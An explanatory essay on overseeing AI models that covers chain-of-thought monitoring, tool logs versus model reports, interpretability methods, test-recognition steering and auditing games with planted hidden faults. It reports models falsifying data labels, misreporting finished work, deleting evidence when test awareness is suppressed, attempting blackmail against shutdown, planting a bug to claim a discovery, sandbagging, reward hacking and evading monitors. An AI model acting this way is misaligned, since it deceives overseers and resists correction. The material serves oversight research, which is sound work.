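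OpenAI is fairly confident that significant direct grading of the chain of thought didn't cause the change, and quite confident that the model's architecture didn't either. Controllability rose during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to work without written reasoning, and the company is still investigating why. If OpenAI is right about the grading, the advice from Baker's experiment to leave the reasoning alone is necessary but not sufficient, because a developer can follow it and still end up with a model that controls its reasoning well.

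In adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes evade monitors, including some of OpenAI's own, though OpenAI had mostly told it to avoid detection. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could use unrelated text to hide the kind of reasoning that a hard task requires. The risk therefore seems greatest for misconduct that Astra can carry out with little written reasoning. The AI Security Institute agreed that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but didn't test whether Astra does so.

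Outside reviewers may see only a summary of the model's reasoning, and in the institute's tests, up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. A hospital that plans to monitor a vendor's agent through such summaries should find out how often they would be missing.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) treats the model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. The company released Astra because it respected restrictions better than Sol did in tests. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misconduct and 73 of Sol's. But the monitor judged the chain of thought, so a model that reveals less there could receive fewer flags without behaving better. For the two models to have misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have had to catch Astra's misconduct at less than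 half the rate it caught Sol's ($34/73 \approx 0.47$). That seems unlikely for conspicuous acts such as deleting cloud data without permission, but more plausible for deliberately poor work.

The technology site Gizmodo pointed out that several OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI now expects that, if later models decline in the same way, it will soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misconduct. It says it won't accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The alternatives it is studying include monitors that read a model's activations.

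### Records the model doesn't write

A chain of thought is the model's own account, however good the monitor that reads it. The systems around the model produce other records. For example, when an agent asks to open a file, the software that runs its tools logs the request, whatever the agent later writes about it.

| Record | What produces it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
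| Chain of thought | The model | Plans, doubts, awareness of a rule | Whether the stated reasons drove the action |
| Final report | The model | What the model claims to have done | Whether it did it |
| Tool log | The software that runs the tools | Which actions the model took, and in what order | Why it took them |
| File changes | A comparison of the files before and after | What is different now | Whether anyone wanted the change |
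| Test run | The test program | Which tests passed | Whether the tests were any good |

Models sometimes misreport their work. On programming tasks chosen to encourage this, OpenAI found that Sol made false claims, such as saying it had completed actions or checks when it had not, about four times as often as Astra. Follow-up questions may not expose a false claim. Apollo Research found from the data labels themselves that Astra had falsified them in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated false claims or failed to correct them.

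Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, compared what models promise with what their tool logs record. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files that contained planted errors. They could read the files one at a time, as the procedure required, or send them all to a batch tool. Shin scored the text for whether the model agreed to the procedure and the log for whether it complied, and subtracted one rate from the other:

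$$\text{compliance gap} = \text{verbal compliance rate} - \text{actual compliance rate}$$

Under the default prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to read the files individually in all ten sessions but used the batch tool every time, a gap of 100 percentage points between what it said and what it did. None of the six models read any file individually in the 60 default sessions, although overall they agreed to do so at least 90% of the time.

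The design gives reasons to doubt that models ignore procedures this often. Shin describes the default prompt only with the words "check these files" and doesn't print it in full, so it is unclear how plainly it asked models to read each file individually. When the prompt added "do NOT batch read", four of the six models read 90–100% of the files individually, though GPT-4o still read none that way. In another experiment, one mid-session correction fixed all 30 sessions that received it. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026.

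Compliance depended on the task. Models that had to record a reason for each decision did so 97% of the time, but only 4% of sessions followed an instruction to find and mask personal data before analysing a document, even though there was no batch tool to use as a shortcut. Shin's explanation is that training rewards text that people like, and people like to see reasons but can't see whether the masking came first. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't vary the rewards to test it. The result is still a warning for hospitals, because privacy rules require steps like masking patients' names first, and a finished report doesn't show whether that happened.

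Ten volunteers then tried to judge from the text alone whether a model had complied. After excluding one who had information from the tool logs, Shin found that the majority of the other nine recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions. AI judges averaged 40–53% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible verdicts.

Shin also claims a proof that no reader, human or AI, could ever detect the gap from text. It relies on the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. If $B$ is the behaviour, $Y$ the text and $f(Y)$ any judgement based on the text, then

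$$I(B; f(Y)) \le I(B; Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. In words, no amount of clever reading can extract more about the behaviour than the text contains. But the text could still contain a good deal. To reach the stronger conclusion, the proof assumes that whatever the text fails to predict about the behaviour is independent of the text, which comes close to assuming the result. The AI judges' scores suggest that the text did carry some information.

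The weaker conclusion is enough for most purposes, and it describes the same problem the detective had with Bob's alibi. Suppose an agent writes "I read every file individually" in 95% of the sessions in which it did so and in 90% of those in which it didn't. The sentence then multiplies the odds that the agent complied by only $95/90$, or about 1.06. A complete log of file accesses shows whether the agent read the files individually, provided that the agent can't alter the log.

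At a gate, a reviewer should therefore ask for the test output instead of a statement that the tests passed. The reasoning is still worth reading, because an admission in it can direct a reviewer to the right part of a very long log. A chain of thought that admits no problem deserves much less weight, especially from a model that writes little. Logs don't show everything either, since an agent can open all 50 files one at a time and ignore their contents. The errors planted in Shin's files help reveal this, because an agent that ignored the contents would be unlikely to find them.

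## What can interpretability show that outputs and stages cannot?

Suppose two AI agents each find files that would incriminate them, and both decline to delete the files. One would do the same anywhere, but the other has recognised a test and would delete them in real use. Their tool logs look the same, and so may their written reasoning, because a model doesn't always mention that it has recognised a test. A reviewer at a gate would approve both. Interpretability researchers try to tell such agents apart by examining their activations, which takes white-box access. A hospital that rents a vendor's model has to rely on the vendor or an auditor with the weights to do this.

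For each token, a language model keeps a list of thousands of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. Researchers treat the list as a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many of their methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. The further the vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the concept.

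### Finding concepts in activations

A linear probe measures how far an activation vector extends in one chosen direction. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, built probes for the difference between tests and real use from 203 pairs of prompts. The direction $d$ runs from the average activation for real use, $\mu_{\text{real}}$, to the average for tests, $\mu_{\text{test}}$, and has length 1. A new activation $h$ gets the score $s$:

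$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{test}} - \mu_{\text{real}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{test}} - \mu_{\text{real}} \rVert}, \qquad s = d \cdot h$$

Suppose a toy model has only two numbers per activation, and the average activation is (4, 5) in tests and (1, 1) in real use. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $d$ is (0.6, 0.8). The average test activation then scores 6.4 and the average real-use activation scores 1.4. A new activation of (3, 4) scores 5, which is closer to the test average.

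Manek tried such probes on 11 open models and got AUROC scores between 0.59 and 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5. Several of the models did no better than chance when Manek asked them whether a text came from a test. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest probe score, but only 51% of its usable answers were right. The gap between its probe score and its answers may be smaller than it looks, because it gave a usable answer only 60% of the time and Manek reports the score for each model's best layer, chosen on the same questions that produced the score.

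A probe shows correlation, so it may pick up information that the network contains but doesn't use. In the same way, someone could guess which ward a hospital form came from by looking at the handwriting, although nobody who processes the form pays attention to the handwriting.

A probe also finds only the concept its builder had in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a concept chosen in advance. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary:

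$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in $f$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. In the standard version, training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activating features. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, activating a feature at strength 2 adds 0.2 to the second term, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than 0.2.

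Researchers have to work out what each feature means. They read the texts that activate it most strongly and check which words it makes more likely. A language model often writes the label, and a label such as "fake or suspicious content" is an interpretation of a pattern. The feature's activation, like a probe's score, shows only a correlation with what the label describes.

### Testing whether a concept affects behaviour

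To find out whether a direction matters, researchers can change it and see what the model does. In steering, they add a multiple of a vector $v$ to the activations while the model is working:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it. The vector can come from a probe, an SAE feature or the difference between two prompts.

Steering provides evidence of cause, but it needs careful controls. A weak push has no effect, and a very strong one makes the model incoherent, so researchers have to show that random vectors of the same length don't change the behaviour in the same way. Even then, they have learned only what happens under an artificial push. In ordinary use, the model's activations may never vary enough in that direction to affect its behaviour.

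Circuit tracing works backwards from one output to the features that led to it. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram in which arrows between features show their estimated influence. A common estimate of how much a feature with activation $a_i$ contributed to an output score $y$ is

$$a_i \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}$$

If a feature's activation is 2 and each extra unit raises the score for "Paris" by 1.5, the feature's estimated contribution to that score is 3. This estimates the feature's causal effect on one prompt only, and it treats the network as linear. Researchers can check an important contribution by suppressing the feature.

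### Putting activations into words

Developers can also train a model to summarize the content of an activation vector in words. Anthropic calls such a model an activation verbalizer and used one to study Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Anthropic warns that the summaries may contain invented details, but regards a concept as solidly established if it appears in them consistently, especially across several tokens. Even then, the summaries are only evidence that the activations represent the concept, and don't show that it influenced the answer.

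A cheaper method gives a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates what an activation generally inclines the model to say, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change at token $t$ affects the final layer at that token and at every later token $t'$. They averaged the effect over tokens and over 1,000 prompts:

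$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final layer into a score for each token. The function norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging removes effects specific to one text.

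For example, a user wrote about taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and added that the pain was gone. The lens gave "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" while the model was still reading the user's message. For an ordinary dose of 1,000 mg, it gave "safely", "safe" and "maximum".

| Method | What it takes in | What it gives out | Correlation or cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations, and labelled examples to build the probe | A score for one chosen concept | Correlation |
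| Sparse autoencoder | Many activations without labels | A dictionary of features that people have to interpret | Correlation |
| Steering | A prompt, and a vector to strengthen or suppress | The altered model's behaviour | Cause, under an artificial change |
| Circuit tracing | One prompt and one output | A graph of the features behind that output | An estimate of cause for that prompt |
| Activation verbalizer | One activation vector | A description in ordinary language | Correlation, with possible inventions |
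| Jacobian lens | One activation vector | A ranked list of single tokens | An average causal effect on words; whether a concept mattered in one case takes a further experiment |

### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic examined the model's internals, in what the company believes was the first such audit of a leading language model. It did so because, according to its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, as training went on the model said more and more often that it was being tested, and models rarely misbehave when they say so. Discarding the runs in which the model said this and judging it on the rest would have been reliable only if the model always mentioned recognising a test.

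The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a middle layer and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On tests of misbehaviour, the features that grew the most included those for fake content, fiction and machine-generated text. The researchers then selected ten features related to tests or unreality and made four more vectors from pairs of opposite prompts, such as one calling a scenario fictional and one calling it real. They steered the model away from each of the 14 in turn.

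On 100 honeypots, the unaltered model never misbehaved, and more than 80% of the time it said it was being tested. Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made it mention tests much less. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, usually in 1–5% of the honeypots and at most in 8–9%. Ten random features of the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the network isn't enough to cause it.

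In one honeypot, the model learned that a scan was about to uncover its misconduct and that it could delete the evidence without leaving a log. The unaltered model refused on ethical grounds and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a vector for "undergoing testing", it did its routine work and then deleted the evidence. A reviewer who read only the original refusal would have had no reason to suspect that recognizing a test played a part.

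If a model has no failures on 100 honeypots, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of about 3% on its failure rate. With the most effective vectors suppressed, the model's failure rate was well above that bound.

The altered model's 8–9% rate isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use, though. It comes from the most effective of 14 vectors. Anthropic also can't rule out that some vectors represent ethical concepts as well as test recognition, so that suppressing them weakens both. In the file example, the altered model didn't discuss the deletion, which is unusual when models misbehave on such tests without steering, so steering may have damaged its reasoning. In 1,000 runs of an earlier version, the features' natural activity predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

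The effect also varied between tests. Suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and more than 40% of the sabotage scenarios without steering. Anthropic concluded that test recognition accounted for only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement. Results from the early version support this. Suppression made it misbehave much more than the final version, and sometimes more than Sonnet 4, so something in the later training had improved the model's behaviour apart from its recognition of tests.

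The model mostly misbehaved by following harmful instructions, and Anthropic found no sign of a hidden aim. The company suspects that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. That would be much less sinister than scheming, but tests would still make the model look safer than it is.

### What later analyses added

By February 2026, Anthropic was using SAE features, attribution graphs and models that describe activations in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing test recognition again led to modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, but it reduced stated awareness of tests more than unstated awareness. A steered model that no longer mentions tests may therefore still recognise them, so such experiments could underestimate how much the recognition matters. In June, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's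 internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

Internal evidence can also help determine whether an agent that breaks a rule represents its action as a breach, which tool logs do not show. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive steps to finish a task. Anthropic found that features for unsafe or rule-breaking actions were often active at those moments, so ignorance of the rule is an unlikely explanation. The finished Mythos 5, a later model, still acts recklessly at times, and Anthropic reports similar internal signs that it is aware of the transgression.

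Steering with the rule-breaking features, however, made Mythos Preview more likely to go ahead in some situations and led it to hold back or refuse in others. Vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, and vectors for negative emotions made them less likely. A developer who relied on correlation might have suppressed the rule-breaking features and, in some situations, removed what was holding the model back.

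### Words the model didn't say

Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to Sonnet 4.5 in a test where the model has access to a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens gave "leverage" and "compromise" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. The lens also gave "fake" and "fictional".

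The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and similar words from the activations. The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180, or about 7%. In most of the altered runs the model still refused, because it considered blackmail wrong. The result agrees well with the earlier experiment, although the researchers found their directions by a different method. However, the two experiments used the same model, which Anthropic both built and studied.

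The lens can also show a reviewer where to look. After Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in an operating system, it decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens gave "panic" at the point where the model changed its plan, and "fake" before the model had written any word connected with deception. In another case, researchers had trained a model to exploit biases in the scorers used to train it, and to hide this from users. The lens gave "reward" and "bias" even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23. It gave neither word for a comparison model without the hidden aim.

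Internal evidence can also explain why a training method works. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles whenever someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions, by asking for a progress report on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for ethical words that had grown stronger in training raised the score back to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model. The outputs showed that the model had become more honest, and the removal showed that most of the improvement on this test depended on those directions. On a second benchmark, removing them reversed only part of the gain.

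### Rare faults and false alarms

Researchers can also use internal readings as an alarm. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a feature for deception, reward hacking or a similar concept was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. When the behavior is rare, nearly all the flags can be false positives even if the alarm is accurate.

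Suppose a probe catches 99% of bad cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, and one case in 10,000 is bad. A million cases then include 100 bad ones, of which the probe catches 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless cases. The chance that a flagged case is bad is

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0098$$

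or about 1%. The same arithmetic binds every monitor. It makes no difference to the formula whether the alarm comes from a probe, a model that reads chains of thought, a script that scans logs or a person.

The probe is still useful, because a reviewer would read about 102 flagged cases to find a bad one, compared with 10,000 cases picked at random. A second check with the same error rates would leave 98 true alarms and about 100 false ones if its errors were independent of the first check's. If both checks made mistakes on the same cases, as the hospital's gates might, the second would help much less.

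A Claude model sorted Anthropic's flagged transcripts into groups, and researchers discarded the groups in which a feature was active for an innocent reason, such as reading about deception or writing a story about it. People then read the most worrying of the remaining transcripts. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the grading criteria for its work, which it eventually found. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt and shame was active as it considered doing this. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems it found but never rewarded or penalised the model for its feature activations. Doing so could have taught the model to evade detection.

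Reducing the false alarm rate to one in 10,000 would make about half the alarms true. But by the $3/n$ rule, showing that the rate is that low takes about 30,000 harmless cases with no alarms. The 99% catch rate is even harder to establish, because researchers need known bad cases to measure it. They often use models deliberately trained to misbehave, and the internals of a model that developed a hidden aim unnoticed might differ from those of these models.

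### What it means to find nothing

The comparison of early and final versions of Sonnet 4.5 showed no growth in any feature for deception or secrecy. Anthropic noted that this doesn't conclusively rule out strategic deception, and each method could miss it. A probe for test recognition won't detect a plan to steal data. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so it may omit the relevant representation. Even if the SAE captures it, someone may have mislabeled the feature. A feature that activates only on a rare trigger won't stand out if no test contains that trigger.

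Gurnee and colleagues don't consider their lens sufficient for monitoring either. It names only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. It also doesn't show how the concepts are related. A list with "user", "lie" and "refuse" might come from a model about to lie to the user or from one refusing to. The experiments also suggest that well-practised behaviour can bypass the representations the lens reads. A model that had misbehaved in the same way thousands of times in training might do so again without any telltale word appearing in the lists.

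How much reassurance a clean search provides therefore depends on how often it would find a hidden aim that was really there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overseer puts the chance of a hidden aim at 10%, and that the search finds such an aim 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9} \approx 4\%$$

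If the search would find it only 10% of the time, the chance stays at about 9%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for a capable schemer.

### How much to expect from interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in April 2025 that understanding models' internals was urgent because models' abilities were advancing faster than people's understanding of them. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued the same year that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI but could be useful as one safeguard among several. His team also shifted that year from trying to explain networks fully towards more pragmatic goals.

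These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei is arguing about how much people need to understand and Nanda about how reliable the methods are likely to become. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment gives some support to both. It revealed an influence on the model's behaviour that might not be visible in the model's own text, but the features it identified explained only a small part of why the model behaved well in one run and badly in another.

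Carlsmith has practical and fundamental concerns about interpretability. The practical concern is that current networks are very hard to understand and that this could persist or get worse. More research might solve that, especially if AI systems do much of it, but it might not solve the fundamental concerns. A system far more intelligent than people might use concepts they can't grasp, and some functions that networks compute may have no short explanation. "Triple the input" fully explains the toy network with one weight, but no description of a table of a million unrelated entries is much shorter than the table itself.

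These fundamental concerns seem to damage some uses of interpretability more than others. To show that a model has no harmful aim, an overseer might need to understand nearly all of its computation. Finding out whether recognising a test contributed to a particular refusal requires much less understanding, and Anthropic's researchers made progress on it with 14 vectors and a set of honeypots. Carlsmith expects the most promising approaches to combine the study of behaviour with tools for looking inside the model. Steering already does this, since researchers alter the activations and judge the result by the model's behaviour.

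## Which methods find more hidden faults when tested side by side?

Researchers need to know a model's hidden faults to measure how often a search finds them, so they plant the faults. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to misbehave in a particular way and hide it. Auditors who don't know the fault then investigate the model and report what they suspect, and the first group marks their answers right or wrong. The organisers can compare methods by giving auditors different access or tools.

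### Games with human auditors

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model a hidden reward-hacking objective, then trained it further to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. So auditors can find a hidden objective even in a model trained to conceal it. But four teams are too few to rank methods, because teams differ in their people as well as their tools, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again.

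Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) faced the same difficulty in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A single team of auditors examined only ten models to find the ones trained to sandbag, which means doing worse on tests than they could. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and probes looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that either method would have won the game.

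### A game that can be repeated

An AI agent can play the same game many times because it starts each run with no memory of the last. Sheshadri and colleagues used such repeated runs to compare tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one flattered every user, another subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed it but treated other people normally.

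The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations demonstrating the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour, such as reports of evaluations in which the model had displayed it.

Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. An automated interrogator extracted confessions, and another model rewrote the answers to remove whatever gave the behaviour away. In the milder version of this training, the models learned to imitate the rewritten answers, while the stronger version also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession produced $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

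The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions, it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

Three of the extra tools changed how the agent could prompt the model:

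- With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply, and the model has to continue from there.
- With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own.
- With text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside any conversation.

Each of these also had a "scaffolded" version, in which another model wrote 20 or 100 prompts at once and the agent received all the results.

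| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Five white-box tools were in the comparison. Two of them steered the model, one towards honesty and one towards the kind of answer it gives when prefilling draws out a confession. The others were an SAE, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) and the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last. Whether these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

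| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of the white-box tools | Best black-box results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% | 86.6% with scaffolded text completion |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse than chat alone | 82.6% with scaffolded text completion |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Almost none, at about 34% | Modest gains |
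| Demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse than chat alone | At most 2.1 points better than chat alone |

Text completion probably did so well on the first two kinds of model because they had learned from raw documents, and text completion prompts them to write more text like those documents. On models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, nine of the 12 extra tools made the agent perform worse than it did with chat alone.

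### What the black-box lead means

The three leading tools count as black-box because they don't read activations, but a person in a chat window normally can't use them. User sampling and text completion require control over the hidden markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, and a vendor may not give customers that control or let them prefill responses. A hospital with ordinary access to a vendor's model would get a result closer to the 35.5% in the first row.

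The extra access didn't help by itself either, since the unscaffolded tools did no better than chat. The gain came when another model wrote many varied prompts. The comparison with the white-box tools is uneven, because the agent could give the scaffolded tools a hint. If it suspected a bias towards Russia, for example, it could request 100 prompts on that subject. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle always returned readings from the same 50 general prompts, where a loyalty that appears only in policy discussions may leave little trace. The results therefore show that these particular white-box tools did worse, but they are weaker evidence about what an agent could find if it could choose which conversations to examine.

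The success rates can replace one of the invented figures used earlier for a search that finds nothing. Suppose again that the chance of a hidden fault is 10% beforehand, and that someone checks all ten guesses and never mistakes a harmless quirk for a fault. With a 58.0% success rate, a search that turns up nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5%:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.42}{0.1 \times 0.42 + 0.9} \approx 0.045$$

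On models that learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and the same search would lower the chance only to about 8%. The assumption about false alarms is also generous. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a harmless model, and an agent that has to make ten guesses would always do so.

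### When evidence doesn't lead to the answer

Some tools produced good evidence, but the agent failed to use it to guess the planted behaviour correctly. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One model's planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by typing in the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the format of programming-competition problems, which pointed to the right subject, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

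The agent never used the tool for unscaffolded text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

A tool could also take an agent's time away from better work. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of those runs the agent used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Adding interpretability readings to a review carries a similar risk, because each one takes up a reviewer's limited time and attention, and a misleading one can make the review worse.

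White-box evidence helped in some cases. One model opposed regulation of AI but not of other things. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with the SAE, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. It found it in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with scaffolded prefilling or text completion. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. User sampling helped there because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic when it had to write the user's messages.

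Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may close part of the gap. Their investigator, Haiku 4.5, was a small model even at the time, so some tools may have scored low partly because of its limits.

### When the model will or won't explain itself

If a model readily describes its own behaviour, a white-box tool may seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark to separate what such tools add from what questioning the model would reveal. The researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions by a rule they had chosen. Each case had ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and the rule used between one and four of them. For example, the correct answer might be yes only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above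 70.

A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason. Another third learned to give a false reason that named none of the right fields, and the rest received no training in explanation. An auditor then saw ten decisions, with or without further information, and had to predict the model's decisions in 90 other cases. One language model worked out a rule from the evidence and another applied it, and this procedure was the same for every tool. These were the average shares of correct predictions:

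| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking for the explanation worked at least as well as any white-box method when the explanation was true. It did slightly more harm than good when the explanation was false, while gradient methods helped. The basic gradient method measures how quickly the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" changes when the numbers representing a field shift slightly. If the gap hardly changes, the field probably isn't in the rule. Relevance patching is a more elaborate gradient method.

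The other white-box methods failed because they measured the wrong thing. Zhong and colleagues examined what made each method's scores vary between fields. Whether a field was in the rule explained about 56% of the variation with relevance patching, but only about 2% with the logit lens, where the field's identity explained 47%. The lens could show that the model was processing a car's colour, but gave almost no sign of whether colour affected the decision.

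Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any white-box tool can add. Let $Y$ be the model's decision in a new case $X$, $D$ the ten known decisions, $V$ the model's explanation and $W$ the tool's output. Then

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ measures, in nats, how much $W$ reveals about the decision beyond what the auditor already has. One yes-or-no answer that is a complete toss-up carries about 0.69 nats. A tool that adds 0.005 nats can improve accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. If the explanation already gives the whole rule, $I$ is zero and even a perfect white-box tool adds nothing.

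Another baseline in the same experiment makes the gains from gradients look less impressive. A simple program listed decision rules that fitted the ten known cases and took a vote among those rules. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions without inspecting or querying the model, so relevance patching was hardly better than this program when explanations were false. But the program was given the form of the rule, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't know.

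For rules with four fields, every method predicted only 57–61% of decisions, while always giving the more common answer could score up to 60%. Gradients still helped identify which fields mattered, though ten known decisions were too few to determine the thresholds. Gradients were most useful when few decisions were known. With three instead of ten, relevance patching led by about 10 points if the model gave no explanation or a false one.

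### A bias that the usual test missed

An ordinary test for gender bias changes the stated gender in a text and compares the model's answers. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) compared this with a test that changes the model's internal activations. They removed the stated gender from 1,000 loan applications, steered the activations from masculine to feminine in small steps, and fitted a straight line to the model's predicted chance of bad credit at each step. The slope shows how strongly the prediction depends on the model's representation of gender.

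They then tried a different input-output test, giving each applicant a first name instead of a stated gender. In this table, a negative number means that the model predicted bad credit less often for women:

| Model | Changing the stated gender | Steering | Names used almost only by one sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −0.91 |
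| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 |

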